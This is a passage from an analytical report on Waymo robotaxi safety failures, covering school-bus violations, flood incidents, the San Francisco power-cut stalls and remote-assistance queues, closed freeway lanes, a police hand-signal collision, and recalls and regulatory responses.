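But Waymo also has very few cars. Koopman compared 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars (12 per 100 cars) with about 7,000 violations in an area of roughly 700,000 residents (about 1 per 100 people). By this measure, Waymo was about ten times worse. Harris assumed just over 100 Waymo cars and 2.1 million other vehicles in greater Austin, and calculated that Waymo had 65 times as many violations per vehicle.

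Both ratios probably overstate the difference, because a robotaxi spends far more time on the road than a private car. NHTSA's October 2025 figures of two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 vehicles imply that each robotaxi drives about 1,000 miles a week, while a private car driven 12,000 miles a year covers about 230. Adjusting for mileage reduces Koopman's ratio to between two and three and Harris' to about 15. Harris' figure also counts vehicles from across greater Austin, many of which rarely meet one of the district's buses.

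A fair comparison of human drivers and robotaxis would divide each group's violations by its encounters with stopped school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo how many of these encounters each of its vehicles had. The cameras on the buses record violations, but calculating the rate for human drivers would also require counting those who stopped.

Koopman adds that about 98% of the people who received a ticket in Austin in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because any one person encounters few stopped buses, while the cars running Waymo's software encounter a great many. But because the cars share software, a working fix takes effect in all of them at once, whereas ticketing can't correct all human drivers at once.

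Koopman argues that in each situation a robotaxi should drive at least as safely as a careful and competent person would, not just as safely as the average driver. By that standard, the five human drivers who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street do not excuse the robotaxi that passed it sixth.

### The federal query and the possible causes of the repeats

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the update in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles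 over school bus safety violations*. The event of 22 September 2025 had not led to a citation either, so the absence of citations does not rule out further violations.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Austin counted 19 violations before the update was complete and about six after it, the opposite of NHTSA's pattern. The incidents NHTSA counted after the fix must therefore include many from other places or from Waymo's internal records.

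Greater exposure could partly explain why most of the incidents came after the hotfix. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete. If NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026, its count covered about 35 school weeks after the fix. Incidents in those weeks could outnumber those in the earlier nine even if the weekly number had fallen by two-thirds. Waymo was also expanding its service area in Austin, so its cars passed more buses.

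Better reporting is a plausible cause in cities without bus cameras, where people may have started watching for Waymo's cars after the news from Atlanta. It explains little in Austin, where the same cameras ran before and after the fix and the district reviewed the earlier footage.

If the fix was incomplete, cars would still have driven off to clear the way for a bus. The 1 December violation is consistent with this, but a video from outside the car can't show what the software had calculated.

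There is better evidence for a second weakness in the system itself. Koopman found that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, which doesn't match the recall report's account of cars that yielded and then moved off. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, also said that some cars had not stopped at all. By mid-November 2025, Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 incidents between them, but Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the mechanism in its report. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the Atlanta schools had been counting incidents since May, which suggests that some happened before the August release. Videos from Atlanta also show a Waymo car crossing a double yellow line at least three times, which looks more like overtaking a parked vehicle than making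 room for one.

It is unclear what this other weakness was. The December session on light patterns suggests that Waymo was checking whether its cars recognised the signals reliably, so perception may have been the weak part in some incidents after all. Koopman speculates that Waymo had switched to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions. He expects such models to do well in ordinary traffic but to be hard to correct in less common situations that have their own rules.

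Human error caused the car to move off on 12 January, but no public evidence shows how many other incidents involved a remote assistant.

Waymo's records could help distinguish between these causes. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of any remote assistance in each incident known by December 2025, and for a reconstruction of the car's planned path and the movements it predicted for other road users. The reconstruction would show whether the car had detected the bus's signals and whether it was moving to clear the way. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Koopman expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

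## Floods and power cuts that affect many vehicles at once

A storm or a power cut can put hundreds of self-driving cars in the same difficulty within an hour, and they then all depend on the same remote assistants, recovery crews and telephone hotline. By contrast, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in different places and on different days.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 the airport in San Antonio, Texas, recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain. Two flash flood warnings were in force in the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Waymo had opened its service in the city less than two months earlier. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street, and the water swept it away.

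According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" on a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The report defines the defect as the possibility that, on higher-speed roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

By this account, the car detected the water but responded wrongly, by slowing down instead of stopping. Late detection would be a different problem, in which the car brakes but reaches the water before it can stop. At a moderate deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 53 metres to stop from 64 km/h but only about 13 metres from half that speed, so slowing down would have made it easier to stop.

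Waymo left the report's field for the cause empty. The designers may have chosen to have the car drive slowly through water rather than stop, because other drivers may hit a stopped car from behind on a fast road. That would explain why the defect is limited to higher-speed roads. Or the system may have underestimated the depth, since cameras and lidar detect the water's surface and not the road beneath it. Perception would then have contributed to the defect, but the planner could still have stopped for water of unknown depth.

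According to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*, this was the second recent case in San Antonio of a Waymo car having trouble with flooding.

### Keeping the cars away from floods

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain as an interim remedy. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded higher-speed road. The limits applied to all 3,791 driving systems in the recall. They made it less likely that a car would encounter deep water, but didn't change how the software would respond if it did.

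A month later, on 20 May, a storm in Atlanta showed the weakness of this approach. The Next Web reported that streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and that Waymo's weather monitoring relies partly on these official alerts. In San Antonio, warnings had been in force on the day of the incident.

Waymo said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that an empty car in Atlanta "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the car drove onto the flooded road, so it may have stopped only once it was in the water. A passenger in another car told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the car got stuck when it tried to pull over into a flooded church car park. Pulling over is normally the cautious choice, but in a flood the car also has to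 find a place that isn't under water.

Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. It returned to San Antonio in September with software that it said was better at detecting floodwater and adjusting the car's route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). In October it opened the service to all riders there, as KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports.

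It is doubtful whether these updates are the final remedy. In its 11 May letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended recall report. No such report appears to be public as of early December 2026. By contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* describes a finished software remedy for Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones.

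Flooding still caused problems after the updates. On 18 November 2026, a Waymo car blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another stood disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) says the cars seemed unable or unwilling to drive through water. If they stopped at the water's edge, that was safer than the response in San Antonio, but they still obstructed traffic. The reports don't establish whether the disabled car had driven into the water before it stopped.

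### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described its part in the event in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Three weeks before that filing, the company had claimed that the number of stalled cars was confidential.

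Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. But in some cases, a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

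The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with two other accounts. SFMTA wrote *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) draws on text messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark traffic signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
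| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual volume |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo's hotline about a car blocking the way to a fire; ten minutes later the dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of obstructions than at any other time that day |
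| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

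Waymo adds that not all of the stops happened at dark signals and that some may have had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It also says that the retrievals include cars parked out of the way of traffic. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been more than four successful crossings per long stop.

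The city's transport agency, SFMTA, counted 42 reported incidents with self-driving vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. SFMTA considers its figures incomplete because staff had more urgent work than recording obstructions.

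The accounts also differ on when the trouble began. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable issues with dark signals in the first hours. But dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m., and the car at the substation was blocking traffic well before the surge in requests, so the surge doesn't explain every obstruction.

### How the requests piled up

The average number of assistants busy at once equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes one minute, about 17 assistants are busy on average (1,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 16.7). If each car sends ten requests an hour, about 167 are busy.

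A company can cover ordinary variation in requests with a few extra assistants. With 17 assistants and requests arriving at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly three minutes, because the staff have almost no slack. Adding five assistants reduces the wait to about two seconds, but those 22 assistants cannot handle a workload that requires 167.

Waymo disclosed at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Suppose 70 assistants serve 1,000 cars, each request takes an assistant one minute, and each car drives for five minutes after an answer before it sends its next request. Without a queue, each car would send ten requests an hour. But the assistants can answer only 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 14 minutes. It spends five of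 those minutes driving, one with an assistant and about eight in the queue. At any moment, about 580 of the 1,000 cars are stopped and waiting for an assistant.

This example is probably worse than the real event, in which each car made about two long stops on average over eleven hours. Waymo has not published the figures needed for a closer estimate, including how many assistants were on duty and how long they took. The 70 assistants also had to serve Waymo's other cities.

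The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car to proceed when it cannot move because the car in front is still waiting for an answer. Smith suspected that companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests were inadequate, which would make delays longer than the shortage of staff alone would.

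Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's account that the cars waited as designed. But the design depended on a quick answer and included no adequate response if none came. In ISO's terms, that is an insufficiency of specification. Smith writes that a system that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably closer to level 3 automation, which relies on a person to take over, than to level 4, which does not.

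### Why failures in a fleet are not independent

Human drivers also make mistakes at dark junctions, but different drivers make different mistakes. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida reports Koopman's point that computer drivers lose this independence because they all react in the same way. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, in which one condition produces the same failure in many units at once.

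Two fleets with the same average failure rate can affect traffic very differently. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 is stalled 2% of the time, independently of the others. About 20 cars are stalled at any moment, and rarely more than 35. In a second fleet, all 1,000 cars are stalled together for 2% of the time, or about a week a year. Only the second fleet can bring a city's traffic to a standstill.

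The power cut fell between these extremes, because the vehicles crossed most dark signals successfully. Koopman gives the example of a fleet in which 98% of the cars respond correctly to a large disruption. Out of 1,000 cars, 20 would then respond incorrectly at the same time, when emergency crews most need clear roads.

The assumption of independence also affects safety statistics. If 1,000 cars each drive for an hour during the same power cut, they provide 1,000 hours of driving but evidence about only one power cut.

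Backup resources can fail for the same reason as the cars. The outage that turned off the traffic signals also affected Waymo's depots. Smith points out that if it had cut all wireless communication too, the cars could not have received remote assistance. An earthquake could cause all of these failures and also block roads.

### Koopman's conditions for safe remote assistance

Koopman argues that a service that relies on remote assistance is safe only if the vehicle detects when it needs help, the assistant understands the scene and has the time and means to resolve the situation, and assistants rarely make mistakes.

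Koopman's main worry about detection is that over-confident machine learning will keep a vehicle from requesting help. Almost the opposite happened in the power cut, when cars requested help at many junctions, although Waymo says they could confidently recognise inactive signals in most contexts. An unnecessary request does little harm on a normal day, but during the outage it occupied an assistant whom another car may have needed more.

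It is less clear how well the assistants understood the situation. An assistant watching one car's video could probably see that a signal was dark, but not that hundreds were out. Waymo itself had more information, since it had detected dark signals by noon, yet it kept the service running for almost six hours. One reason, according to The Voice of San Francisco, was that PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

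Delay was the clearest problem, because cars stood in junctions while waiting for responses to their requests. The means of intervening were also limited. SFMTA's general procedure is for firefighters to signal to a car by hand first, then contact the company through the car's speaker, and move the car themselves if the company can't do so remotely.

Public accounts of the power cut don't report any wrong answers by assistants. But such mistakes do happen, as when the assistant wrongly answered "No" about a school bus in Austin three weeks later. A long queue could make them more likely if it puts assistants under pressure to answer quickly.

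### What Waymo changed after the power cut

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can react earlier. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, in which case cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", product director Chinmay Jain said in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). According to SFCTA, Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

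The blackout marking changes how a car should interpret a signal that looks dark. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that the cameras wrongly classify one working signal in 1,000 as dark. Only about half of the signals that look dark really are, so confirmation is valuable. If an outage darkens nine signals in ten, more than 99.9% of those that look dark really are, so confirmation takes time and adds almost no information.

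The marked area must match the outage closely. If it includes streets that still have power, a car there could fail to see a red light and treat the signal as dark, with no assistant to correct it. Judging the change would require the number of requests and long stops per dark signal in another large outage.

The change also does little to address other causes that affect many vehicles at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

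### The cost of narrowing the domain

A robotaxi company's fastest remedy is to narrow the operational design domain. Waymo imposed its flood limits on the day of the San Antonio incident, long before it had new software. But such limits work only if the company learns of the danger in time. Official alerts can come too late, as they did in Atlanta, and suspending service whenever heavy rain is possible would halt it on many days when no street floods. Weather limits also can't keep cars away from floods that have other causes. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how its cars would respond to a burst water main.

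Suspending service also doesn't clear the streets immediately, because cars still have to finish their trips and park. In the power cut, reports of obstructions peaked after the suspension. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 a.m., when cars were already stuck. Five days later, it suspended service indefinitely at 4 a.m., before the next storms, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Suspending service early prevents more stalls but leaves passengers without service for longer.

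Passengers in San Antonio went without the service for about five months. When robotaxis are suspended in a storm, people who rely on them have to travel another way, and some will take cars driven by people. Waymo told the March hearing that in San Francisco its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. If this advantage also held in heavy rain, suspending the service would put passengers who switch to human-driven cars at greater risk. But the figure covers driving in general, and the San Antonio incident is a reason to doubt that it applies to floods.

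The same remedy is harder to use for power cuts and earthquakes, because they come without a forecast, when the cars are already on the road. SFMTA wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to test those plans with city agencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

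Koopman proposes a full-scale drill on San Francisco's streets, like the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years. A drill could reveal simple problems that are easy to miss in a written plan, such as a hotline that nobody answers. On 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut, San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times without getting an effective response, and the company addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

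## Closed freeway lanes and police directing traffic, 2026

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in April, May, October and November 2026. Between these incidents, the company changed its software and restricted where the cars could drive, but the problem kept recurring. In May, another Waymo car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, then moved off too early and collided. In all these cases, people had temporarily changed the rules of a road, and the system had to recognise the change from cones, signs, vehicles or gestures.

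Waymo had opened its freeway service in November 2025 and knew that such situations would be difficult. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Waymo software engineering director Pierre Kreitmann told reporters shortly before the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

### Thirteen events in April and May

Waymo described the spring events in recall report 26E035, which it sent to NHTSA in June and amended on 2 July. On 11 April a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. The road crews had planned these closures in advance, so a good enough schedule could have kept the cars away even if they misread the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' "awareness and response to freeway closures".

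On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes where construction was under way. This time the freeway was open, and the cars drove between the cones into the closed lane next to theirs. A passenger, Elliot Slade, described a similar ride that month to CBS News in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

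### How a car ends up between the cones

According to Waymo, the May events happened because its system failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. The report's wording leaves it unclear how many of the seven cars had each problem.

To recognise a closed lane, a self-driving system has to treat a whole row of cones as a barrier. The gaps between cones can be much longer than a car, so a system that checks only for obstacles will find a free path between them. Like the yellow tape that emergency crews stretch across a street, the cones serve mainly to signal that the way is closed.

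The two causes can also combine. Suppose the system estimates a probability p that the next lane is closed. Let C be the cost that the planner assigns to entering a closed lane and H the cost of staying behind a hazard, such as a vehicle braking hard. A planner that minimises expected cost will change lanes when

p × C < H

If H is 50, C is 100 and the system is only 30% sure that the lane is closed, the expected cost of entering is 30, which is less than H, so the car enters. Better recognition that raised p to 90% would keep the car out, and so would doubling C, which raises the expected cost to 60. But at a less obvious closure, where p is only 20%, the car would enter even with C doubled, because the expected cost would be 40. Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs hazards, and a real planner considers many more factors, but the example shows how a fix can work at the closures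 engineers tested and fail at one that looks slightly different.

### The June remedy and the return to freeways

The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, all those that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The report Waymo submitted to NHTSA on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms. According to the 2 July version, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also improves the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects a possible construction zone.

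Waymo also changed its operations by improving how it identifies planned construction zones and allowing remote assistants to do more if a car enters one. The second change is useful because a car that has already driven past the cones needs a safe way out.

Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. On 29 July it announced that public freeway rides would return gradually, starting in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, as Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. By then, passengers had gone about ten weeks without freeway trips.

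Waymo was confident enough in the fix to include areas with construction when it resumed freeway driving, according to a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. The new software would therefore have to handle closures regularly.

### Eleven more events and California's ban

Waymo counted another eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. The cars failed to recognize lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of Waymo's recall filings. On 6 November the company narrowed the operational design domain to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into a work area marked with cones.

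| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions, then measures to improve awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones in the Bay Area | Freeway pause, then new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | New restrictions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a work area marked with cones | Further restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

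The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for self-driving vehicles, singled out two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The dates come from Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and suggest that the Burlingame cars were among the eight in Waymo's count.

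On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from all freeways in California. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the DMV also noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective actions that followed the May events. The DMV chose a narrower measure than state rules allow, since it can revoke a permit altogether over an imminent hazard, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. To have the freeway ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

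Waymo then confirmed that it had paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. According to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), the pause affected Phoenix, Miami, Austin and the two Californian markets, five of the 13 areas where the company operates. The cars can still use surface streets, but Koopman told The New York Times that losing freeways is "a real problem for the airport business".

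On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. This appears to be the whole driverless fleet, as Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. All of them had been under the interim freeway restriction since 11 November. On 30 November Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

### Passing a police roadblock that moves

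The officers on Interstate 280 were carrying out a traffic break, also called a rolling roadblock. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars enter the freeway, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead of them, where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash.

The Waymo car tried to pass the patrol car, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. There were no cones or signs, and no map or construction schedule would have listed the roadblock. The road beyond the patrol car was probably clear, since a traffic break is meant to clear it. Waymo has not explained what the system detected, but the planner may have treated the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle, in which case overtaking it was the normal response.

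The June remedy probably didn't cover this situation. It improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on any stretch of freeway.

### Why the closed-lane events came back

The simplest explanation is that the June remedy did not generalise. Like the May closures, the closures near Burlingame and on 9 November involved active construction. Waymo had changed the software to recognise such zones and give them priority, yet cars drove into them again. Waymo said the new recall concerns "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo has not said publicly what was unusual about them.

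More freeway driving could also have contributed. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo had added Austin to its freeway markets since the May pause and expanded its California service area in August. Cars that drive more on freeways encounter more closures, so the number of events can stay high even if the cars handle each closure better.

Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 events in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the daily rate fell by about a fifth. If the remedy had prevented nine out of ten events per mile, the cars would have had to drive roughly eight times as many freeway miles per day in autumn as in spring to produce that rate. That is possible, because Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring period, but it has not published the mileage.

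The counts are also a weak basis for comparison. All 13 spring events happened on three dates. One confusing closure can mislead several cars, so the number of events depends partly on how many robotaxis pass it. Counting closures instead of cars would be a better measure, but with only a few closures in each period, chance would still have a large effect.

Some of the events probably resulted from different weaknesses. Missing a sign at a ramp, driving between cones and overtaking a patrol car are different errors, and fixing one may not help with the others. This explanation fits the traffic break well but the construction zones less well, unless the June software corrected either the recognition problem or the priority problem and only part of the other.

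A later software release may also have undone part of the repair. An earlier release that changed the system's predictions had caused cars to drive off from stopped school buses. Waymo's autumn count begins on 1 October, two months after public freeway rides resumed. If the cars entered no closed lanes in August and September, a new release and growing exposure to closures both become more likely causes. The count may also begin in October only because the company's review did.

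Waymo's records could settle much of this. For each event, the logs should show whether the system failed to identify the lane as closed before the car entered it, or identified the closure but had the wrong priorities. Engineers could replay the autumn sensor data through the May, June and October software. If all three versions entered the lane, the June remedy never covered that kind of closure, but if only the October version did, a later change caused the problem. To measure exposure, Waymo would need to count every closure its cars encountered, including those they passed correctly, and report the share they entered under each version.

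Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn events, but 11 events are too few to show much about how dangerous the behaviour is. Even if the events were independent, the absence of collisions would be consistent with a collision probability as high as 24% per event, at the 95% confidence level. Several cars entering the same closure, like many cars driving through the same power cut, provide less evidence than the same number of independent events.

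### An officer hidden behind traffic

Waymo filed a second recall, 26E087, for the same 4,488 systems on 19 November. It concerns junctions where people direct traffic by hand, and it followed a collision on 8 May. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* gives the sequence of events from the filing.

1. An officer signalled to a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the stop line.
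2. Cross traffic temporarily hid the officer from the car's sensors.
3. The junction appeared clear, and the car drove into it.
4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

Waymo had reported what is almost certainly the same crash to NHTSA in May. In that account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), police were directing traffic at a junction in Austin at about 10 a.m., and one officer had waved the other car through. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h) and slowed to yield, but the cars collided at their front corners. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. The month, the police presence and the order of events match the recall filing, although the public copy omits the exact day.

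The May report states that the Waymo car stopped and went ahead after the cross traffic had cleared, but not that an officer had told it to stop. A reader would conclude that the car had misjudged a gap, when it had disregarded an instruction that still applied. The report also records that the car was inside its operational design domain, so by Waymo's own account the system should have been able to handle the junction.

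The system had detected the officer and interpreted the gesture correctly. Waymo found that the system did not reliably retain the instruction while the officer was hidden, according to Tiền Phong. Without the instruction, the car waited for a gap and went, which would be reasonable at an ordinary stop sign.

Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. The recall became public so late partly because the company and NHTSA were discussing how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control. Waymo has linked only this one collision to the weakness. A car that moves off too early often won't hit anything, so a lack of further collisions would not show that the update works. A better test is how often cars move off against an officer's last instruction, especially after losing sight of the officer.

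### Why an instruction has to outlast the view of the officer

A stop signal from an officer applies until the officer changes it. The gesture may last only a second, so a system that responds only to what its sensors currently detect will lose the instruction when the officer lowers an arm, even if the officer is still in plain view. The system must store the instruction with its source and time, and follow it until something cancels it. Uber's car in Tempe lacked similar memory when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

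Suppose an officer holds traffic for 30 seconds on average and is equally likely to release it at any moment. The probability that a stop signal still applies after the officer has been hidden for t seconds is then

exp(−t/30)

This is about 90% after 3 seconds, 72% after 10 seconds and 37% after 30 seconds. Even at 30 seconds, driving off would be a poor choice, because a wrong guess can put the car in front of a driver the officer has just waved through, while waiting usually delays the car by a few more seconds.

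The system also needs a rule for when to stop waiting, because the officer may leave while a truck blocks the view. The car could wait until the view clears and look for the officer again. If nobody is there, it could ask a remote assistant before returning to the normal rules. Waymo has not disclosed which rule its update uses.

### When human direction overrides signals and maps

Traffic signals and maps show how a road usually works. Police direct traffic when the usual arrangement doesn't suit the situation, such as after a crash or when a crowd leaves a stadium. American traffic law therefore generally requires drivers to follow the officer, even against a red light. A robotaxi that follows the signal instead may drive into traffic that the officer has just waved through.

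WFTV reports that after the freeway ban, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said of automated vehicles that "many times, it can't understand context". That describes the traffic break well, but the Austin crash had a narrower cause. The car interpreted the officer's directions correctly and then failed to act on them.

Obeying every gesture would create new problems. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. The system has to judge who has authority, which vehicle a gesture is meant for and whether it can safely comply. A uniform or high-visibility vest helps show who has authority, but a driver who has just witnessed a crash may be directing traffic in ordinary clothes. The right response depends largely on the surroundings,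 as it does with a construction worker's hand-held stop sign.

Officials can avoid some of these difficulties by notifying companies of closures electronically. California took this approach in April with new rules for autonomous vehicles, which the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Emergency officials can ask a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This suits a crash scene or a fire that closes a street for an hour. It is less useful for a traffic break, because the roadblock moves and a car at 100 km/h covers 3.3 kilometres in two minutes. Electronic notices also can't keep up with an officer directing traffic at a junction, so the car still has to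 follow hand signals.

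## Searching for triggering events before deployment

Developers learned of most of the weaknesses described so far from incidents on public roads. ISO 21448 requires them to look for weaknesses much earlier. According to the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must search systematically for insufficiencies in the specification and implementation, identify the conditions that could trigger them, and decide whether the system needs changes.

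The search can start from a list of things that happen on roads, from the design of the system, or from recorded driving.

### Checklists of objects and events

The easiest way to begin is with a list. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) published a checklist in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, based on their experience with autonomous vehicle projects. It covers the operational design domain, objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and faults. The objects include parades, funeral processions, farm animals and low-flying aircraft. The events include pedestrians crossing far from a junction, people reserving parking spaces with chairs, and road users who stay still when others expect them to move. The checklist also includes harmless things that might make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, such as falling leaves or a bouncing drink can.

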